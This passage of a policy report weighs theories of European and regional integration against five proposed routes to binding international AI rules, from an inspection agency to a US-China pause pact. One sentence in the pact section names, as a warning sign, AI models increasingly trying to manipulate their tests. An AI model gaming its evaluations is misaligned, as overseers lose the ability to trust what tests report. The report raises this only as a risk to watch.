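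Political differences then made compromise harder. Tanzania's government was building a socialist economy, while Kenya's welcomed foreign companies. After Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania refused to meet him, so the three presidents' council, which had to settle major disputes, stopped working. The community collapsed in 1977. In 1999, the three countries signed a treaty to revive it.

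The Central American Common Market looked more like a success for Haas's theory. Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua founded it in 1960, and Costa Rica joined soon after. Technical officials ran most of it without much public attention, and trade among the members grew about eightfold by 1968. But Honduras had little industry, so it was buying manufactured goods from its neighbours behind a common tariff and selling mostly farm products in return. Honduras was already demanding special treatment when El Salvador invaded in July 1969.

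The war lasted about four days and was mainly about Salvadoran migrants in Honduras, so trade arguably did not cause it. But at the end of 1970 Honduras resumed charging duties on its neighbours' goods, which it would have had less reason to do if it had been satisfied with its share of the common market's gains.

Neither group had the leader Mattli considers necessary. Kenya was too poor to compensate its partners properly, and no Central American country was able to try. The United States paid for some of the Central American institutions but opposed a plan to give selected factories privileged access to the regional market. The two cases are good evidence that perceived unfairness can wreck an agreement even when technical officials work well together. They are weaker evidence about the United States and China, since all eight countries were poor and depended heavily on farm exports.

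### Three groups that might govern AI

The entries in this table are inferences from Nye's and Mattli's conditions, since neither wrote about AI institutions. "Middle powers" means the EU and countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea.

| Condition | United States and China | United States and its allies | Middle powers without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal members | Partly | No | Mostly |
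| Leaders with compatible values | No | Mostly, despite disputes over regulation | Mostly |
| Benefits that seem fair | No | Doubtful | Untested |
| An outside reason to cooperate | Weak so far | Moderate | Strong |
| A leader able and willing to pay | None that both would accept | Able, but its willingness is doubtful | The EU, with limited means |

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies, but the United States has about five times as much computing power for AI. The Chinese Communist Party controls the courts and can give orders to companies, while American companies sue their government and finance politicians. Each government tends to see the other's progress as its own loss, and their truce over chips and rare earths was only for a year. Outside pressure to cooperate would have to come from the danger of AI itself, which so far has led mainly to a proposed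 channel for reporting incidents.

America's allies have elected governments and independent courts, and most of them worry about China. Several control important steps in making chips, so they are less dependent on the United States than their share of computing power suggests. But President Trump's threat to limit chip exports to countries with digital rules he disliked gave them reason to doubt that the United States would treat them fairly. The US government can offer its partners chips in return for cooperation, as it did in the Gulf, but it has shown little interest in being bound by a common body.

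A dominant member that plans for the rest can provoke resistance, as the Soviet Union did in Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. In the early 1960s the Soviet government backed a scheme for each member country to specialise. Romania feared that this would keep it mainly a supplier of food and raw materials, and refused to let Comecon plan its economy. An American-led AI group might meet the same resistance if it expected its other members to remain customers of American laboratories.

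On paper, the middle powers meet the conditions best. Many already work together in the network of AI safety institutes, and all could suffer if the United States or China cut off chips or models. The EU has officials, a court and a budget to build on. Nobody can yet tell whether members would consider their shares fair, because the countries have hardly any joint costs or benefits to divide. Their main weakness is that most leading developers are in the United States and China, so a common authority would have relatively little frontier AI to govern.

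But rivals have accepted inspections without meeting most of these conditions. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For 13 years, American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors did the same outside a plant in Utah. No common body could overrule either government, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The precedent suggests that Washington and Beijing could verify a narrow agreement without integrating, although a missile is much easier to recognise than a forbidden training run.

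### The trouble with having one main case

The six founders of the Coal and Steel Community had similar economies, elected governments, a common enemy, American support and a recent war behind them. Because all five conditions were present, we cannot tell from the Community's founding whether four of them would have been enough.

Telos' *Treaty of Rome*, an essay on the treaty's first 50 years, argues that Europe's starting circumstances cannot be repeated. In 1945 almost everyone on the continent lived in a country that a dictator had ruled or a foreign army had occupied. Many people had lost faith in their own governments, so giving up some sovereignty looked like an advantage. By the time the Economic Community was working, both the economies and people's confidence had recovered. According to the essay, nearly all the members would probably choose a shallower union if they could start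 again.

A serious objection to using Europe as a model for the United States and China is that neither has suffered a defeat that would make its people want less national control, and both see AI as a way to become stronger. But Telos also describes a deeper cause of integration, which is that governments join common institutions as they lose the ability to control events inside their borders. AI could have that effect too, though it would probably affect a small country like Belgium long before it affected China.

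One proposal to reuse Monnet's method worldwide has so far failed. European Voice's *Monnet's lessons for global governance* (2009) suggested that a global system for trading carbon emissions might play the role this century that coal and steel played in European integration. The idea had many of the right features, including a specific task and a danger that every country shares, but seventeen years later governments still run separate carbon markets. The article had warned that Europeans pooled their sovereignty only after exhausting the alternatives and suffering "overwhelming costs".

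Scholars have made the problem worse by choosing successful cases. Moravcsik complains that studies of international officials, often Monnet and Delors, concentrate on negotiations known to have succeeded. The studies then describe what these officials did and credit them with the result. A study of AI diplomacy could repeat the mistake by examining only summits that ended in an agreement.

Researchers can test separate mechanisms elsewhere even if nobody can repeat the whole European process. Niemann and Schmitter concede that neofunctionalism is not a general theory of regional integration, because it assumes developed, diversified economies and democratic governments. But Mattli (2005) finds that several of Haas's insights also apply outside Europe, though it criticises the method of some of Haas's later work on other regions.

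The Andean Community is a good test of one mechanism, because it copied the European Court of Justice fairly closely. Its tribunal opened in 1984, and national judges can ask it how to interpret the common rules. By 2007 it had answered well over a thousand such questions, but more than nine in ten were about intellectual property, mostly trademarks. In that field, companies had rights worth suing over and national agencies applied the common rules every day. Most other fields lacked these conditions, and the court received few questions about them.

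The Andean result supports a limited version of Sandholtz and Stone Sweet's theory, in which a court gains influence where companies and agencies use it. Companies might likewise bring an AI tribunal disputes about rejected safety certificates, but nobody would have an obvious reason to sue over a secret military model.

*European Integration*, a chapter on building stronger global institutions, is more optimistic and treats Europe as a useful model for the world. It notes that Europeans also had different languages and currencies and a long history of war. That is a fair answer to the claim that old enemies can never share power, but not to the objection about size, since France and West Germany both needed allies and markets that neither could provide alone.

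### Europe's timetable and the pace of AI

Europe's first supranational body took just over two years to create, but the later steps took much longer. The table shows how long each took and includes two AI institutions for comparison.

| Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Schuman Declaration, May 1950 | Coal and Steel treaty signed, April 1951 | 11 months |
| Schuman Declaration, May 1950 | Treaty in force, July 1952 | 26 months |
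| Schuman Declaration, May 1950 | Maastricht Treaty signed, February 1992 | Nearly 42 years |
| China's proposal for WAICO, July 2025 | Founding agreement signed, July 2026 | 12 months |
| Draft of the EU's AI Act, April 2021 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | Just over 5 years |

Governments can evidently still sign a treaty about as quickly as they did in 1951. But WAICO's agreement apparently requires much less of its members, and the AI Act took more than twice as long as the Coal and Steel treaty, even though the EU already had a parliament, a court and majority voting.

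AI can change a good deal during such negotiations. The Commission's draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. If AI took over much of the research on new models and progress doubled in speed, the 26 months it took to set up the Coal and Steel Community would bring as much progress as 52 months at the earlier pace.

An international body might also struggle to prove that progress had sped up, because developers have commercial reasons to keep their research secret. Its inspectors might see the acceleration but not be allowed to show other governments what caused it.

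Integration theories offer little help in judging whether a gradual approach is fast enough. Ruggie and colleagues explain that Haas never specified how long it takes for pressures to build, interest groups to organise or officials to propose something new. His own forecasts put political union much too early.

The case against gradualism is therefore strong for dangers that arrive soon. An agency that began with shared tests and waited ten years for the power to stop a training run might get it too late to matter. Its rules could also go out of date while governments were still ratifying them.

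Europe's pace varied, though. *European Integration* attributes much of the delay over common standards in the 1970s to the unanimity rule. The Single European Act later introduced majority voting. An AI body that could update technical limits by majority vote would not need a new treaty for every new kind of model.

### Whether an early start helps

Defenders of early institutions can argue, as Pierson did about the EU, that what governments create first is difficult to replace. Telos compares the Treaty of Rome to a bud whose leaves unfolded over 50 years. Moravcsik notes that, according to theorists of international regimes, rules last even after they become inconvenient because they are hard to renegotiate.

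An AI treaty signed now could include emergency powers that most governments hope never to use. After an accident, governments would only have to agree to use those powers, which is quicker than negotiating new ones. The quota clause in the Coal and Steel treaty worked this way. Ministers would not let the High Authority use it in 1959, but it was still available when the steel industry needed it in 1980.

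But weak institutions can also become locked in. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs every party's consent for an amendment, so a single government could stop the others from strengthening it. The Luxembourg compromise of 1966 discouraged majority voting for most of the next twenty years. Founding a weak AI body quickly may even do harm if governments use it as a reason to reject a stronger one.

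AI might weaken the argument for lock-in. If it made it much easier to draft treaties and compare proposals, governments could replace a bad institution sooner. It would do less to speed up the political steps, such as winning 67 votes in the US Senate.

Researchers could test the objection about speed by recording when evidence of each serious danger became public and when a binding international rule on it took effect, then comparing that delay with the time the same ability takes to spread. In hacking, models that anyone can download have recently trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The Coal and Steel treaty took 26 months, roughly four to six times as long. If the delay stayed above two years for several dangers in a row, gradualism would be too slow for those dangers, even if it eventually produced good institutions.

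Lock-in needs a different test, since a new agreement may come quickly just because its subject is easy. Researchers would have to compare similar subjects with and without an existing body, and check whether governments used that body's staff, definitions and voting rules when they wanted something stronger. If governments kept setting the old bodies aside and building new ones, starting early would have gained them very little.

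## What the theories imply for five proposed routes to binding AI rules

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counts 49 proposals for new AI organisations, but notes that governments have lately preferred to extend existing bodies and rules. The five routes below differ in who would join and how much each member would give up. The designs and the forecasts credited to their proposers are the proposers' own. The judgements about which theory favours which route are this report's inferences from the theories' premises.

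### An inspection agency on the nuclear model

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would set safety standards and check compliance. Countries that did not comply could not import advanced chips. The agency would grow out of the network of safety institutes, so its first members would be the United States and its partners. Other countries would join to get chips and assistance in using AI.

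The nuclear agency's board of 35 governments decides most questions by simple majority and its budget by two-thirds. An AI agency modeled on it would presumably use the same voting rules.

Belfield proposed that the institutes first test the new models of 2025. A permanent secretariat for the AI summits, which a different government organises each time, would also help. Checks on companies would start with comparing what developers had published against what they had promised. Auditors would enter data centres only in the last of five phases.

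Belfield expects this to take years or decades, and trusts the early structures to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures" for closing loopholes. This describes spillover without using the term, so neofunctionalism is the theory most favourable to this route. Belfield also makes the usual neofunctionalist argument that companies would rather not give a dozen regulators the same information in a dozen formats. But the institutes have tested several generations of models and written common guidance without gaining any power to monitor anyone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar organisation and leaves open how to persuade governments to take part.

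The view based on core state powers is the least favourable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers, even though most of them lack the military AI programmes of the United States and China. The answer therefore depends on whether inspectors can rule out a secret training run without learning military secrets. Belfield mentions a method in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The method protects secrets well because the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing, but a late response doesn't prove that there is a training run, since the chip may just be processing customers' queries.

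Demand for such a body has grown. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new organisation that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI crossed agreed thresholds. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. This mostly fits Hoffmann's argument, which implied that international control would appeal most to states without frontier developers, although Japan and India fit it less well.

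### A joint project with a 52% American vote

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that governments build AGI together. The nine founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that matter to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later.

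Members would not train frontier models outside the project without its permission. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ calculations, a hundred times the threshold for the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work, and half the computing power would be in the United States. Leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut down the data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model.

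Countries that stayed out but trained nothing above the limit would get cheap access to the models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all trade in AI. Forethought suggests that some of the other democracies first form a coalition, which would give them more bargaining power when they approach Washington.

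Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would own 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. New members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone, but major questions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the vote.

If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67%, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision. A founder with an average share could then block one unless countries outside the founding group made up the difference. But companies that buy equity get no votes. Once shareholders without votes owned 22%, the United States' 52% would be two-thirds of the remaining 78%, enough to decide major questions by itself.

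The main text of the proposal prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, so the United States would need at least five allies. The draft treaty in the appendix omits that condition, though it is probably the most important provision in the plan for America's partners.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought bases the design, had a similar safeguard. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the American share could never fall below 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, and therefore some European support. Members later renegotiated the agreement, as they had promised, and the 1973 terms capped the American vote at 40%.

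The view that threats force states together is the most favourable to this project. The project resembles Riker's federal bargain, in which one group extends its reach and the other gives up some independence for protection. Forethought thinks the project is more likely if American leaders come to believe that AI could soon start improving itself very quickly. Liberal intergovernmentalism explains why the United States, which needs the project least, would get most of the votes. Allies might put pressure on Washington by threatening, for example, to refuse to supply chip-making machines. Forethought argues that such threats might not have to be very credible, because the project would ask little of Washington. Liberal intergovernmentalism casts doubt on this, because in Moravcsik's bargaining model an empty threat does not change what the other side would get without a deal.

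Core state powers are again the main obstacle. Genschel and Jachtenfuchs found that governments prefer common rules to common capacities, and a joint AGI project would be the largest common capacity anyone has proposed. Intelsat avoided the problem because armed forces built their own satellite systems. An AGI project could not do so as easily, since civilian and military users would want the same model. The promise to renegotiate is also weaker here. The draft treaty allows until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first, to renegotiate. By then, whoever controlled the AI might no longer need partners, so the switches and the divided model matter more than the votes.

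The outcome therefore depends on whether the US government both fears coming AI developments and needs something only its allies can supply. Forethought calls the note a work in progress and its view tentative, and defends the note mainly as preparation for a sudden change in political mood.

### A partnership of middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "AI bridge powers" train frontier models together, in a partnership without the United States. These are countries with good researchers and some computing power, but too little of it to compete alone. The blueprint doesn't list founders or set a voting rule, but it says that long searches for consensus have held back earlier projects, and that governments should supervise an appointed leadership that can act quickly.

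Members would hand over less authority than in Forethought's project, because they could still train their own models. They would contribute money, chips, data or staff to a few shared facilities, and in return their companies would get guaranteed access to the results. Governments unwilling to commit fully could join as research partners. The partnership could begin by renting computing power, but according to the blueprint, relying on foreign owners for long would recreate the dependence the partnership is meant to end.

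In October 2025, known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The EU plans to have five large centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, which would narrow the gap considerably if the plans hold and American capacity does not grow. Talent is the stronger argument, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though many of them have jobs in California.

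Rosato's account of European integration fits this proposal better than it fits much of Europe's history. The blueprint presents a choice between depending on foreign AI and falling behind without it, and weaker states facing that choice have a reason to combine against stronger ones. These countries also come closest to meeting Nye's conditions.

Liberal intergovernmentalism is the theory least favourable to a joint frontier model, because every potential member has a decent alternative. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports on a brief in which the UN's scientific panel advises that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build smaller ones for particular tasks. The better these options are, the less a joint frontier model adds. Abecassis and colleagues reply that suppliers can cut off access, and that security agencies may stop companies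 from publishing their best models. Euratom's founders also worried about losing access to uranium, but their plan for a common enrichment plant lost its appeal when the United States offered cheap fuel.

So the partnership's prospects depend on whether foreign models stay cheap and available. But the partnership would run mostly on American chips. If the United States cut off both its models and its chips, the middle powers would have an overwhelming reason to build their own models but far fewer chips to build them with. The blueprint partly acknowledges this problem in a note.

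This route would also produce binding rules only for its members. The blueprint suggests that a strong model could give them more say in talks with the United States and China. This is plausible, but having more say falls far short of establishing an inspectorate.

### A club that certifies national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each member country's regulator would license AI developers, large training runs and big data centres. The organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each regulator was doing its job. A country without the staff to monitor its companies could ask the organisation to do it.

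The penalty is loss of trade. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and they could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. In the stronger version, a government would have to write these bans into its own law to be certified. International agreements usually suffer because each government hopes another will punish violators. Here punishment would be automatic unless governments acted together to stop it.

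Trager and colleagues describe the board's membership in more detail than its voting rules. They suggest reserving seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries at any given time, alongside other states and outside experts. They proposed starting with a summit that would set milestones, with agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. A smaller group could start by itself. Britain held the first AI safety summit that November, but the resulting declaration set no such timetable.

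The core-state-powers view favours this design most. National officials would keep their jobs and their secrets, and the plan excludes AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes. Neofunctionalists would like it nearly as much. Companies that had paid for compliance would want the bans enforced against competitors, and a firm whose country lost its certificate would press its government to regain the certificate.

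The difficulty arises when a powerful country refuses to join. If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban goods made with American AI, which by now would include many of their own companies' products. Liberal intergovernmentalists would expect them to find an excuse not to. Trager and colleagues see a related danger, that if one major market left, others could follow until the agreement weakened or collapsed.

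One model for a certification club is the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with poor controls on money laundering. Banks avoid listed countries, so small states work hard to get off the lists. In 2016 the task force rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, but never listed it. A certification club might likewise be stricter with Malaysia than with California.

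If the United States did join, the same logic would work in the club's favour. The threat of exclusion makes staying out less attractive, as France and Germany showed when they threatened Britain with a "two-track" Europe. The answer therefore depends on whether the United States helps to run the club or is the country the club has to exclude.

### A US-China pact on when to brake

Wagman's pact on warning signs and agreed pauses would at first include only the United States and China. The signs could include a rapid rise in AI-led research, growing efforts by models to manipulate their tests, a sudden jump in chip use, or methods that make it harder for people to see what an AI system is doing. Wagman advises against negotiating a permanent speed limit, which would be much harder to agree on.

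In its simplest form, the pact would delegate no authority. It would have only two members, so neither could be outvoted, and we can infer that each would keep a veto. Each government would offer the other its own restraint. The first step would be to agree on a list of signs, and this may be a better time than usual to do so. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' September meeting.

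Of the five routes, this one comes closest to what liberal intergovernmentalism predicts, a narrow deal between the governments whose consent is essential. The theory also shows why a government might break the deal. Suppose it would gain 3 by secretly continuing and lose 10 if the other side found out. It would benefit from cheating unless the chance of detection was above 30%. If AI progress sped up and the secret lead became worth 6, the chance would have to be above 60% to deter it. Faster progress would therefore make the pact harder to keep as well as more useful.

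Independent evaluators inside the companies, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed, would not solve this by themselves. Wagman points out that they could report on a laboratory to its own government but would not tell the US government what China was doing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. The pact depends on whether this can also be done in a rival's laboratories.

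Neofunctionalists would expect the least from a pact like this. It would have no staff who wanted new tasks and no companies that gained from using it, so even if it succeeded, it would probably stay as it was. That may be enough for people who are mainly worried about one catastrophe.

### The routes and the theories together

The second column gives the proposers' own judgements. The other three are inferences.

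| Route | What its proposers expect | Most favourable view | Least favourable view | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Gradual growth over years or decades | Neofunctionalism | Core state powers | Whether inspectors can check training without learning military secrets |
| Joint AGI project | Tentatively feasible, and likelier if American leaders expect very fast progress | Threats and crises | Core state powers | Whether Washington is afraid and needs what its allies control |
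| Middle-power partnership | Feasible with pooled resources, if governments act soon | Threats and crises, in Rosato's balance-of-power form | Liberal intergovernmentalism | Whether foreign models stay cheap and available |
| Certification club | Feasible for civilian AI, perhaps with a small group first | Core state powers | Liberal intergovernmentalism | Whether the United States joins |
| US-China pact | Workable without trust, if cheating is detectable and costly | Liberal intergovernmentalism | Neofunctionalism | Whether each side can tell that the other has stopped |

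Entries under "least favourable" can mean different things. Core state powers are a reason to think governments would never set up the inspection agency or the joint project. Neofunctionalists could accept that the United States and China might sign a pact soon, and would only doubt that it would lead to anything more.

The routes are also easier to combine than they appear in the table. A certification club could adopt the warning signs from a US-China pact as the standards it applies to everyone else. A middle-power partnership could give its members something to bargain with if the United States later proposed a joint project.

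### The case against a central body

An inspection agency or a certification club would put a lot of authority in one place. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international bodies to assess whether that would be wise. They argued that one strong organisation has more influence than several weak ones and spares small countries and campaign groups the cost of attending meetings all over the world, but they also raised three objections.

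Central bodies are slow to set up, especially with many members. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Central bodies are also brittle, because a single failure affects everything they cover, and a company or government that wants to capture the rules has only one place to lobby.

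Their third objection is that a treaty can rarely have both many members and strict duties. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations light so that an American president could join without Senate approval. The United States joined but later withdrew despite the light obligations.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed centralised body could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They predicted that AI governance would stay fragmented for the time being, and recommended watching whether the separate bodies contradicted each other, cooperated and filled the gaps between them.

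The prediction has held up well. The AI bodies of 2026 remain separate, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the US and China as moving further apart. The trade-off between breadth and depth is visible too, since the bodies with the most members have almost no authority.

The objection about slowness has held up less well, although WAICO's quick agreement is only weak evidence against it because WAICO seems to require so little of its members. The World Trade Organization, the paper's best example of central power, has become evidence of brittleness. Its appeals court had stopped working two months before Cihon and colleagues praised the organization's influence in February 2020.

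Fragmented governance has not filled the gaps in international law, either. AI-enabled cyber warfare and AI that surpasses people at every task were identified as subjects that international law did not clearly cover. Nearly seven years later, no international body can enforce a rule on either. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General was still urging governments to put AI safeguards in place within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

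A central body would not necessarily have managed better. The refusals of September 2026 suggest that the same governments would have stayed out of it or weakened it. The EU has the strongest powers over foreign developers, and it acted without waiting for a global agreement. On present evidence, Cihon and colleagues were right to doubt that a central body could be both broad and strict, but the alternative has produced few international rules that frontier developers must obey.

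### Signs to watch for

Summits and signing ceremonies are poor evidence that any of these routes is working, because governments can hold them without giving anything up. Better evidence would be a government or company complying with a common rule that required it to do something it had wanted to avoid.

For an inspection agency, the sign of binding rules would be foreign or international inspectors checking a frontier developer that had no right to refuse. A visit by invitation would be much weaker evidence, as would an inspection of a data centre in a country with no frontier developer. An earlier sign would be two large markets accepting one shared test in place of their own.

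Signs of the joint project would appear before it trained anything. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea might agree among themselves on what to demand in return for their chip-making equipment and materials. Later, an American company might cancel a training run because the project had refused permission. The clearest sign would be the United States complying with a major decision after losing the vote on it.

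The first test of a middle-power partnership would be whether a government would pay for a large computing centre in another member's territory, perhaps giving up a national model to do so. If the members chose the centre's location by majority vote and the country that lost accepted the result, that would show they had pooled control.

A certification club would show that its rules bind by rejecting a product from a country its members did not want to offend. If it excluded only small states or existing enemies, its certificates would just reflect the alliances its members already had.

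The US-China pact would be the hardest to follow from outside, since both governments would keep most of it secret. Publishing a list of warning signs would be a first step. If one of those signs appeared, one side would then have to pause a specific piece of work in response, and the other would have to accept the evidence and pause as well. If both sides instead announced that the sign did not count, the pact would have failed even if neither left it.
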